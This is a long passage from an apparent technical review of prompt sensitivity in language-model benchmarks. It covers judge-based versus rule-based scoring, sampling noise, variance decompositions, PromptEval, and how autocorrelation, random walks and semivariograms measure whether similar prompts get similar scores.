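The experiments covered four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH, and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each benchmark had 12 templates. On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid rule compared the probabilities of the options, and the researchers made this comparison only for the open models. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

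On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the rigid rule, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently the four open models ranked from one template to another, rose from about 0.30 with the rule to 0.92 with the judge.

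A standard deviation of 28 points within a 65-point range means that most of the scores were near one end or the other. Three templates at 25% and nine at 90%, for example, would produce it. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the scoring probably failed completely on a few templates. Some of them ask for a reply such as "The answer is [choice]". The model's most probable next word is then "The", and the probabilities of the letters at that point may not reliably indicate which option it would choose.

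Rankings improved less on the other multiple-choice tests. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper also reports judge-scored correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 for these tests, but those include the three closed models, whose lead over the open ones probably makes the ranking easier to reproduce.

Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge if the rules accept different forms of the same answer. On MATH, where the scoring program simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. In a further test, an older model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, was also steadier under the judge. Its deviation fell from 14.1 points under rigid rules to 1.8 under the judge, and its mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

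The third premise also has direct support. Three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

A single faulty prompt can account for most of the apparent sensitivity in a test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran MMLU with four prompts and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The choice of prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated mean. A fifth prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so the length limit cut off many replies. Messing excluded that prompt, but calculated that including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised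 the share of variance due to prompt choice to 70%.

Vague prompts cause a related problem. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, drawn from earlier studies including those of Zhao and Sclar, with ten that state the task and list the labels. On MMLU, the untuned eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a deviation of 14.4 points, and 57.0% with the fuller prompts, with a deviation of 0.6. With minimal prompts, the model often gave every label a tiny probability, so the scorer was choosing between answers the model was unlikely to write. On AGNews, however, the fuller prompts lowered the accuracy of all the untuned models.

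Pecher and colleagues also let the models write freely and searched the replies for a label. With minimal prompts, the same Llama model then scored 4% on film reviews, because it mostly wrote something other than a label. Many of those replies contained no answer, so a judge could not have marked them correct either.

### What a better scorer leaves unexplained

*Flaw or Artifact?* did not test the effect of reordering a fixed set of examples. On MATH, each template came with different examples and accuracy stayed steady, but the other benchmarks provide no evidence about examples. The large order effects reported in 2021 involved a bias toward one label, which scoring with a judge does not correct. If a model assigns a higher probability to "Negative" for a favourable review, it will write "Negative", and any competent judge will mark that wrong.

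Another objection is that a wrong format is a real failure when software reads the output. A program that expects one letter cannot use a paragraph, even a sensible one. Similar prompts can score very differently from one another under a strict parser and almost the same under a lenient judge, so the person who will use the answers has to decide which scoring method matters. This objection is a weaker defense of the Gemma 2 result, which came from comparing probabilities rather than from a program reading replies, though it would apply to someone whose own system classifies the same way.

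Judges are themselves language models with prompts. In reply to the artefact argument, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often 25 judges change their verdicts when only the wording of the instruction changes. Beyond each judge's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with two possible answers. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a new template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

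This weakens the artefact argument only a little. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* compares each answer with a reference answer, which is much easier than rating coherence, and its instructions stay the same when the tested model's template changes. The choice of judge did matter in one case, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested on ARC-Challenge. Its deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The problem is more serious for studies that use a judge to grade quality on a scale.

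### Stable averages, changing answers

The students' marking also shows that correctness on individual questions can change with the template even when overall accuracy is steady. Only 73% of the sampled questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The share was 88% on SimpleQA but 52% on GPQA.

Such changes can leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose that 730 of 1,000 questions always have the same outcome and the other 270 are a coin toss under each template. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(270 × 0.25), or about 8, which is 0.8 points of accuracy. Most of the judge-scored deviations on ARC-Challenge were about that size or smaller.

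Other studies also find that average accuracy stays steady while individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing typically moved average accuracy by no more than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed far more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers across paraphrases. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) detected no change in accuracy under paraphrase for four systems that read pathology slides, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. The paper calls that instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis.

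The difference between averages and single answers also explains some apparently contradictory statistics. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variance of correctness into two parts. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question and *P* the version of the prompt, then

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)].

The term Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The term E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)] is large when the model answers the same question correctly under some versions of the prompt and incorrectly under others. A question answered correctly under half the versions contributes a variance of 0.25 to that average, and one answered correctly under 11 of 12 contributes about 0.08.

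This instability within questions made up about half the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these shares include any random variation in the answers and are upper limits. Messing's figure for the choice of prompt was 2.7%, but that is for the mean over 200 questions, where most of the changes cancel out. Romanou and colleagues also used harsher edits, such as typing errors and stray quotation marks. On multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4.

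Someone who needs consistent answers has to measure consistency separately from accuracy. In a test on clinical records, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy could differ widely in how often paraphrasing them changed the model's answers.

### What chance alone would produce

If a prompt's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *N* items, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this standard formula to language models. With a true accuracy of 85% and 256 items, the number Lu and colleagues used, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

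Testing many prompts and reporting the best and worst magnifies this error. The highest of 24 draws from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 3.9 standard deviations on average. Twenty-four equally good prompts with independent errors would therefore show a range of nearly 9 points, which a reader could mistake for an effect of the prompts.

The errors are rarely independent, because researchers usually test every prompt on the same items. An unusually hard batch lowers all the scores together without changing the gaps between them. The noise in the gap between two prompts comes only from items that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. If two equally good prompts differ in this way on a share *q* of the *N* items, the standard error of the gap is √(*q*/*N*).

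If two prompts each have 85% accuracy and their outcomes are independent, they differ on 25.5% of items (*q*), and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 3.2 points. If they differ on only 8% of items, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the expected range across 24 such prompts falls from nearly 9 points to about 5. Lu's results suggest that this overlap can reduce noise substantially. The largest GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across prompts, although independent errors alone would have produced 1.5.

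Scoring two prompts on the same test items does not always make the comparison more reliable. If one prompt makes the model lean toward "Positive" and the other toward "Negative", a test with too many positive reviews raises the first prompt's score and lowers the second's. A test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews avoids this.

A 40-point spread is far too large to be noise of this kind. The standard error for 256 items is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 3.1 points, and even then 24 equally good prompts would show an average range of only 12 points. Removing the noise also changes a large standard deviation very little. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on SST-2. Independent errors would contribute 2.6 points, and subtracting their variance leaves √(10.7² − 2.6²), or 10.4 points.

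Moderate spreads are more likely to be noise, especially when a study compares many prompts on few items. Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 200 paraphrases of some instructions on 100 items each. At 50% accuracy, the best and worst of 200 equally good prompts with independent errors would differ by 27 points on average. A 20-point gap would therefore be little evidence by itself that some paraphrases are better than others, and the best score would partly reflect luck. Falcon's drop from 81% to 19% after a one-word change is far too large for noise to explain.

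### Repeating the same prompt

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. For the score *A* of a model on question *x* with random seed *ε*,

Var[*A*] = Var_x(E_ε[*A*]) + E_x(Var_ε[*A*]).

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. HumanEval has 164 problems. With that many, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if they are tested on different problems. Testing them on the same problems lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies to one model with two prompts.

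Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, does not guarantee identical results. Messing cites a finding that variations in computing infrastructure alone changed accuracy by up to nine points. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing to differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. An experimenter who collects one answer per prompt can easily mistake either kind of variation for an effect of wording.

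Noise can account for most of a judge's apparent sensitivity to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues changed a prompt's wording, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a different coherence rating to 38% of summaries and Claude Haiku to 21%. But when the prompt stayed the same, DeepSeek V4 Flash still changed 33% of its ratings, while Claude Haiku changed 0.2%. Subtracting these rates leaves about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 21 for Claude Haiku. The researchers advise against interpreting cases like DeepSeek's, because when ratings vary this much on the same prompt, there is little agreement left for a wording change to reduce.

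A model can give stable answers across repeated runs and still be sensitive to wording. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistics on gene activity in tumour and lymph node samples and asked each for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each prompt gave highly stable lists over ten runs at temperature zero. But the lists under two different wordings had only 3 of 20 genes in common for Gemini 3, compared with 17 for GPT-5.2 and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

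The two prompts differed in meaning, which can explain Gemini's change, whereas random generation cannot. One prompt asked for genes chosen by both the size of the effect and the statistical evidence. The other put the size of the effect first and used the evidence only to break ties. On a prompt almost identical to the first, Gemini's list exactly matched a reference ranking by statistical evidence, so changing most of the list may have been the correct response to the new criterion. Claude's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because its list for that same prompt shared no genes with the reference. The study shows that repeating one prompt doesn't test what another will produce, but it is weak evidence that harmless rewording changes the answer.

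### Estimating scores over many prompts

If reasonable prompts give different scores, a score from one prompt is a single draw from a distribution, and testing it on more items does not make it more representative. Messing's framework makes this explicit. For one model tested on *N* items with *V* prompts and *R* repeated answers each, a simplified version of the variance of the mean score is

σ²_item/*N* + σ²_prompt/*V* + σ²_item×prompt/(*NV*) + σ²_repeat/(*NVR*).

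Adding items shrinks every term except σ²_prompt/*V*, which shrinks only with more prompts. Messing tested this on comparisons between chatbot answers, using one judge and one prompt to calculate intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained it only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt. On MMLU, items mattered much more than prompts, so the best plan was to use all 200 available items first and then add prompts. At larger budgets, this gave roughly half the error of a single-prompt test.

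Testing 100 prompt templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would require about 1.4 million answers from each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that collects a small share of these answers and predicts the rest.

In its simplest form, PromptEval uses the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of students. Each template *i* has a quality *θ*ᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty *β*ⱼ. The probability of a right answer is

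P(*Y*ᵢⱼ = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))).

A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The statistical model can therefore adjust when some templates happen to be tested on harder questions.

To spread its tests evenly, the program always picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest. It fits the qualities and difficulties to the results by logistic regression. It estimates a template's score by averaging over all the questions, using the real outcome for those it tested and the predicted probability for the rest. Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a novice might get.

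For 100 MMLU templates, PromptEval estimated these percentiles accurately from about as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations require. It could often estimate the median from only 200 answers, but the extreme percentiles needed more, so the spread across templates takes more answers to estimate than a typical score. The method assumes that a template's advantage is the same for every question on the log-odds scale. It cannot represent a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others, so it is suited to estimating average scores rather than the stability of individual answers.

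Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 prompt formats. Averaged over the 57 subjects, accuracy varied fairly little across formats, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was consistently the best model. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Subjects average about 250 questions each. With that many questions and 65% accuracy, 100 equally good formats with independent errors would show a range of 15 points. The expected range is smaller when all formats are tested on the same questions, but noise could still account for much of the spread within subjects.

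PromptEval did best when it predicted a template's quality partly from the template itself, using an embedding of its text or a list of features such as colons and line breaks. That can help only if templates with similar features tend to have similar scores. The embeddings worked on all three benchmarks Polo and colleagues tried, but the list of features did poorly on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks.

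## Do similar prompts get similar scores?

PromptEval's success with embeddings suggests that templates with similar text tend to have similar scores. Three studies have tested this more directly. Sclar and colleagues followed chains of small format edits. Hintze and, separately, Zhu and colleagues measured how the relationship between two prompts' scores changes with the distance between their embeddings.

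### Chains of three formats

Sclar and colleagues sampled triples of prompt formats, with one edit, such as a new separator, between each format and the next. They reasoned that on a smooth landscape, accuracy should often rise at both steps or fall at both. They drew 300 triples for each of 24 tasks and tested each format on 250 items, counting a reply as right only if it began with the expected answer. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the triples on the 13 multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the other 11.

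If three scores are unrelated, their six possible orders are equally likely, and two of the six rise or fall steadily, so the expected share is one third. The standard error of each measured share is about 0.8 percentage points if the triples are independent, so neither differs detectably from a third. Sclar and colleagues conclude that local search may not work well on formats, giving the example of simulated annealing, a relative of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

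They don't calculate the share a smooth landscape would give, which is much lower than 100%. Suppose every edit adds or subtracts a fixed number of points regardless of the rest of the format, as in Kauffman and Weinberger's model when *K* is 0. Small uphill steps always lead to the top of such a landscape, but a random edit is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If the two edits change different parts of the format, their effects are independent, so half the time the second moves the score in the same direction as the first, and the test has to distinguish a share of one half from a share of one third.

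Partly correlated landscapes fall between these values. Suppose the scores are jointly normal, with a correlation of *ρ* between neighbours and *ρ*² between prompts two edits apart. Successive changes in score then have a correlation of −(1 − *ρ*)/2, and the expected share is 1/2 − arcsin((1 − *ρ*)/2)/π.

| Correlation between neighbours | Expected share of steady triples |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 50% |
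| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0 | 33% |

Taken at face value, the measured shares put the correlation between neighbouring formats near zero. However, sampling noise can produce the same result.

### Noise can look like ruggedness

Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the true effects of the two edits, and let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be the errors in the three measured scores. The measured changes are

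*D*₁ = *d*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₁ and *D*₂ = *d*₂ + *e*₃ − *e*₂.

The middle format's error, *e*₂, appears in both changes with opposite signs. If that format scores too high by chance, the first edit looks better than it is and the second looks worse, so noise makes accuracy appear to reverse direction.

Suppose the effects and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations *σ*_d and *σ*_e. Each measured change has variance *σ*_d² + 2*σ*_e², and the covariance of the two changes is −*σ*_e². Their correlation is therefore

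*r* = −*σ*_e²/(*σ*_d² + 2*σ*_e²),

and the probability that they have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Without noise, *r* is 0 and the probability is a half. If the edits have no effect at all, *r* is −1/2. Since arcsin(−1/2) is −π/6, the probability is then 1/2 − 1/6, or a third. A perfectly flat landscape measured with noise gives the same share as one where neighbouring scores are truly unrelated.

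Noise alone could explain the result only if it were large compared with the edits' effects. In the separate test of single edits under the same strict scoring, 24% of edits moved accuracy by at least five points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation, *σ*_d, is about 4 points. Sclar and colleagues used the same items in the same order for every format, which cancels some of the error. If two neighbouring formats differ by chance on a fifth of the 250 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so *σ*_e is 2. With these values, *r* is −0.17 and the expected share is 45%. To bring the share down to 34%, *σ*_e would have to be more than three times *σ*_d.

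Two details of the test lower the expected share further. First, accuracy on 250 items moves in steps of 0.4 points, so neighbouring formats sometimes tie, and a triple with a tie doesn't rise or fall strictly. The test therefore counts a tie the same as a reversal, although ties are a sign of a flat landscape. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* measures such flatness separately and calls it "neutrality". Second, both edits in a triple may change the same part of the format. Three separators tried in the same place have three unrelated effects, so those triples would rise or fall strictly only a third of the time, even if all effects simply added up. If a quarter of the triples were of this kind, the expected share in the example would fall from 45% to about 39%, including the loss from ties.

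That is still clearly above the measured shares, but a normal distribution poorly describes edits that usually have small effects and occasionally have very large ones. Suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 1 point for three quarters of the edits and 8 points for the rest, and *σ*_e is 1.5. With the same allowances for ties and repeated changes, the expected share is about 34%, even though the edits' effects don't interact.

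The result is therefore consistent with similar prompts having unrelated scores, but also with a case where the effects of edits add up and few edits matter. Hill climbing would fail in the first case but could succeed in the second by finding those few edits. The triples are not enough to support the conclusion about local search, though the earlier finding that capitalization mattered in some formats and not in others does suggest that edits interact.

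An experimenter could remove the ambiguity by scoring the first step on half of the items and the second step on the other half. The middle format would then have two independent errors instead of one shared error, and pure noise would give a share of one half. Ties aside, a share below one half could come only from the landscape.

Sclar and colleagues also recorded the last hidden state of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for ten formats of each task, and trained a classifier to recognise the format from that state. With the 100 most informative dimensions, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. With only two dimensions, its accuracy varied by task and tended to be higher where the formats' scores had a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.42 for prompts with one example and 0.56 for prompts with five. So formats that the model represents more distinctly tend to differ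 more in score, but this comparison between tasks doesn't show whether the two closest formats within a task score alike.

### Measuring distance by meaning

Counting edits suits formats because a grammar can list the possible changes, but embedding distance is more useful for instructions that differ in whole sentences. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) also proposes a weighted distance, in which changes to some parts of the prompt count more than changes to others. This would suit a task where the separator affects the score but capitalization doesn't.

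*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) informally maps how performance varies with a prompt's meaning. It reduces the embeddings of many prompts for one task to two dimensions and plots each prompt's performance as a height. Prompts near each other tended to perform alike, with one region of poor prompts and another of good ones. Near the boundary between these regions, however, a slight change in the prompt could change performance considerably, as in the invented row of scores that jumps from 53 to 90.

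Some prompt optimisers predict scores by assuming that similar prompts get similar scores. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an untested prompt's error rate from the results of tested prompts, giving more weight to those with similar embeddings. The accuracy of these predictions is limited by how strongly the scores of similar prompts are correlated. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) found that, for software settings, the ruggedness of a landscape was strongly related to how well statistical models predicted performance on it.

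Autocorrelation puts a number on this similarity at each distance. To calculate it, a researcher takes all pairs of prompts that are about *d* apart. If *P*_d is the set of these pairs, *a*ᵢ is the score of prompt *i*, and the whole sample has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

*ρ*(*d*) = (1/|*P*_d|) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *μ*)(*a*ⱼ − *μ*)/*σ*².

If the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, a pair scoring 80 and 78 contributes 0.8 to the average, and a pair scoring 80 and 62 contributes −0.8. On a smooth landscape, *ρ*(*d*) is high at short distances and falls as *d* grows. Weinberger's version follows a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. This one uses whatever pairs the sample contains, so the result depends on how the researcher chose the prompts.

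### One task, two sets of prompts

Hintze tested this dependence by using two sets of prompts for the same task, finding errors in statements. ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 100 test cases, ten for each of ten kinds of error, including grammar, logic, arithmetic and factual knowledge. Each case pairs a correct statement with a copy that has one error. In one pair, most of the Great Wall of China dates to the Ming Dynasty in the correct version and to the Tang in the faulty one. A Llama 3.2 model checked each statement, and a second Llama 3.2 model compared the reply with the truth and graded it as right, partly right or wrong.

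The first set contains 1,024 prompts from a single template, which asks the model to check a statement and pay attention to certain kinds of error. The prompts cover every combination of ten such kinds. A program generated the second set of 1,000 prompts by novelty search, which rewards candidates for being unlike earlier ones instead of for scoring well. In each round, the program rewrote a prompt from a pool of up to 256 and compared the new version's embedding with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. Once the pool was full, a new prompt could enter only by replacing a less novel one.

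The template prompts scored between about 0.40 and 0.65, mostly near 0.5, while the diversified prompts ranged from almost 0 to over 0.6 and formed several clusters. The autocorrelation of the template prompts' scores fell steadily as the distance between prompts grew, so Hintze calls their landscape smooth. For the diversified prompts, autocorrelation was low at the shortest distances, peaked at a cosine distance of about 0.3 and then fell, which Hintze interprets as ruggedness.

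The heights of the two curves complicate these labels. The correlation between template prompts never rose much above 0.15, even at the shortest distances, while the correlation between diversified prompts reached about 0.6. By the ordinary definition, a landscape is very rugged if its nearest prompts have a correlation of 0.15, even if the correlation declines steadily with distance.

Noise may explain why the template correlations are so low. On average, 1,024 draws from a normal distribution span about 6.5 standard deviations, so a range of 25 points suggests a standard deviation of just under 4 points. A score based on 200 statements has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. Some of that error would cancel because the prompts share statements, but noise could still account for much of the variation between template prompts. If only a fifth of the variance in measured scores is real, the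 measured scores of pairs of prompts with identical expected scores will have a correlation of just 0.2. The template landscape may therefore be nearly flat, and so smooth in the sense that small edits have little effect, even though the measured scores of similar prompts are almost unrelated.

The diversified prompts provide little evidence about small edits, because no two of them are less than 0.102 apart. Hintze reports a low correlation at "short" distances among these prompts, but those distances start at about 50 times the minimum between template prompts, which is 0.002. Novelty search also favours prompts that are far from the others, so the sample probably contains few pairs near 0.102, which would make the correlation there unreliable.

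Hintze found the same peak in nearly all ten kinds of error, with content omission as a possible exception. These results provide less support than ten separate experiments would, because they all use the same prompts and the same distances between them. A confusing prompt is also likely to lower scores on several kinds of error at once.

### The walks that went nowhere

To connect autocorrelation with the experience of revising a prompt, Hintze simulated random walks through each set, starting 100 walks from each of the 50 worst prompts. At every step, the program moved to a randomly chosen prompt within a maximum distance of the current one, whether or not it scored better, and recorded the best score so far. A walk ended after 50 steps, after ten steps in a row without improvement, or when no other prompt was within that distance. Hintze repeated this for 50 maximum distances between 0.002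 and 1.225.

Among the template prompts, the average best score rose from 0.458 to 0.61 once the walks could take steps of about 0.06. Among the diversified prompts, the average stayed near 0.086 until the maximum step reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then climbed to 0.54. Hintze concludes that walks limited to small changes cannot escape the local optima of the diversified landscape, and that these results confirm the prediction based on autocorrelation.

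However, walks through the diversified set could not move when the maximum step was below 0.102, the smallest distance between any two prompts in the set. Each walk's best score was therefore its starting score. Many prompts must have been farther than that from their nearest neighbour, so walks starting from them would have stayed stuck at somewhat larger step sizes too. These gaps result from how the program chose the prompts. A person revising one of the prompts could write many versions that fall between it and the next one in the sample.

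A walk that accepts every move also cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The walks also started from the worst prompts in the set, which are the least likely to be local optima.

For maximum steps between about 0.1 and 0.4, some walks probably did move but reached only other poor prompts. That would be evidence against ruggedness, because bad prompts would be surrounded by other bad prompts in a correlated landscape. If neighbouring scores were unrelated, a single step from one of the worst prompts would lead on average to a prompt of average quality, and a few more steps would reach a good one.

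The success of the walks through the template set doesn't show that small steps are a reliable guide either, because the program ignored scores when choosing the next prompt. Its best score rises simply because it tries more prompts. If template scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 20 randomly drawn prompts would score about 0.61, the same as the walks.

Hintze also concludes, more generally, that the same task can look smooth or rugged depending on which prompts a researcher samples, and this conclusion holds up better. Hintze cautions that all the results come from Llama 3.2 models and one type of task, and may not apply to other models.

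### Semivariograms

Zhu and colleagues measured the landscapes of three tasks in 2026 with a tool from geostatistics, the branch of statistics that deals with quantities such as the concentration of ore at different places in the ground. The tool is the semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference in score between prompts that are about *d* apart:

*γ*(*d*) = (1/(2|*P*_d|)) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)².

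Two prompts that score 80 and 76 contribute half of 4², or 8. If similar prompts have similar scores, *γ* is small at short distances, grows with distance, and levels off at the variance of the scores once prompts are far enough apart to be unrelated. When the landscape has the same mean and variance everywhere, the semivariogram and the autocorrelation carry the same information, since *γ*(*d*) = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*(*d*)).

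They differ when prompts form clusters. Suppose one group of prompts scores around 10, another around 50, and the overall mean is 30. Two prompts from the same group are both well above or both well below the mean, so they count as strongly correlated even if scores within the group are random. Pairs from different groups count as negatively correlated. Zhu and colleagues encountered such misleading negative correlations because each of their search methods produced its own cluster of prompts. Hintze's diversified scores also formed clusters, so the peak near 0.3 may partly reflect the typical distance between prompts in the same group.

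The semivariogram uses only differences between prompts, so the gap between clusters' averages doesn't affect it at distances where all pairs come from the same cluster. But at longer distances, most pairs may come from different clusters, and the gap then raises the curve. The distance at which the curve levels off may therefore partly reflect the size of the clusters.

The prompts came from runs of three automatic optimisers, and the scores are the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the training items. The Formula task is to translate descriptions of financial formulas into a standard notation, FiNER is to classify terms in financial text, and AppWorld is to carry out multi-step errands in simulated apps. Zhu and colleagues sorted the pairs for each task into 15 distance bands of equal size, calculated *γ* for each band and fitted the curve

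*γ*(*d*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁(1 − e^(−*d*/*a*)).

The constant *c*₀, called the nugget, is the semivariance that remains as the distance approaches zero, and *c*₁ is the part that grows with distance. The range, *a*, sets how quickly it grows and gives an implied correlation of e^(−*d*/*a*).

| Task | Prompts | Range *a* | Correlation at 0.1 | Correlation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
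| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

On Formula, the correlation at a distance of 0.1 is e^(−0.1/0.174) = e^(−0.575) = 0.56. If a prompt's true score is 6 points above average, a second prompt at that distance would be about 3.4 points above average. On FiNER, the second prompt would be about 5.2 points above average.

Zhu and colleagues describe the range *a* as the distance at which scores become effectively uncorrelated, and they call Formula and AppWorld rugged and FiNER smooth. But by their formula, the correlation at *a* is still 1/e, or 0.37, and it falls to 0.05 only at 3*a*. That distance is 0.52 for Formula and 1.99 for FiNER. The FiNER figure is almost the largest cosine distance possible, and prompts for the same task are unlikely to be that far apart. The FiNER curve therefore probably never levels off within the data, which would make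 its range harder to estimate than the other two. Even on the two "rugged" tasks, nearby prompts get clearly similar scores.

### What the fitted curve assumes

The implied correlation has to decline with distance because e^(−*d*/*a*) does. It can't be negative or have a peak at an intermediate distance like the one Hintze found. The fit therefore assumes that similarity fades and estimates how fast. The separate points for each distance band, which Zhu and colleagues plot with bootstrap confidence intervals, are a better check on whether similarity fades at all.

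The implied correlation also leaves out the nugget, which Zhu and colleagues treat as measurement noise. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating how true scores are related, but someone who compares two prompts sees only the measured scores. The correlation between those would be lower, at e^(−*d*/*a*) multiplied by *c*₁/(*c*₀ + *c*₁). The difference could be largest for AppWorld, which has 90 training items. At 80% accuracy, a score on 90 items has a standard error of 4.2 points, and independent errors of that size would account for about a third of the variance in AppWorld scores. For Formula, which has 500 items, the share would be about 9%.

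Geostatisticians also use the nugget for real variation over distances too short for the sample to resolve. The name comes from gold deposits, where one sample can contain a nugget and another taken right beside it can contain no gold. Cliffs in score between almost identical prompts would likewise raise *c*₀. They would count as noise in the implied correlation, so a landscape could have many of them and still look smooth.

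For each task, the sample includes only prompts that ranked among the two best at some point in an optimiser's run, so the results describe the neighbourhoods of fairly good prompts and give little information about how quickly a good prompt can become a bad one. Many of the prompts are also revisions of one another. Later prompts resemble each other because they share ancestors, and accuracy tends to rise during a run, so two late prompts may have similar scores partly because both have been through many rounds of selection.

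Thirteen of the 96 FiNER prompts exceeded the embedding model's limit of 8,191 tokens. Zhu and colleagues shortened them to fit, so the distances don't reflect any differences near the end of those prompts. Leaving the 13 out changed the range only from 0.66 to 0.64, so FiNER's range is more than three times the other two with or without them.

### Distances from different embeddings

The same cosine distance stands for different amounts of change in the two embedding studies, so their results at a distance of 0.3 don't conflict. Hintze's diversified prompts had their highest correlation at that distance, while the correlation for Formula had fallen to 0.18.

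Hintze used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open embedding model, and Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each text as 3,072 numbers. Distances in two embedding models may not be on the same scale, because one model may spread its vectors over a wider range of directions than the other. The same two prompts could be 0.3 apart in one model and 0.1 apart in the other.

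The prompts differ as well. Hintze's template prompts are one sentence long, so adding one kind of error to the list can noticeably change the prompt's meaning. Some FiNER prompts are about 12,000 tokens long, so a new rule may hardly move the embedding even if it changes many answers. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* raises a related objection, that a single embedding of the whole prompt ignores its separate parts.

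A fair comparison would embed both sets of prompts with the same model and preferably also report the number of edits between prompts. The number of edits matters most for formatting changes, because embeddings are designed to capture meaning, and punctuation usually adds little meaning. In Sclar and colleagues' most extreme example, removing two colons raised Llama 2's accuracy by 78 points. The two versions would probably have nearly identical embeddings, so a semivariogram would include the difference in accuracy in its nugget.

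## Are local optima common, and are they bad?

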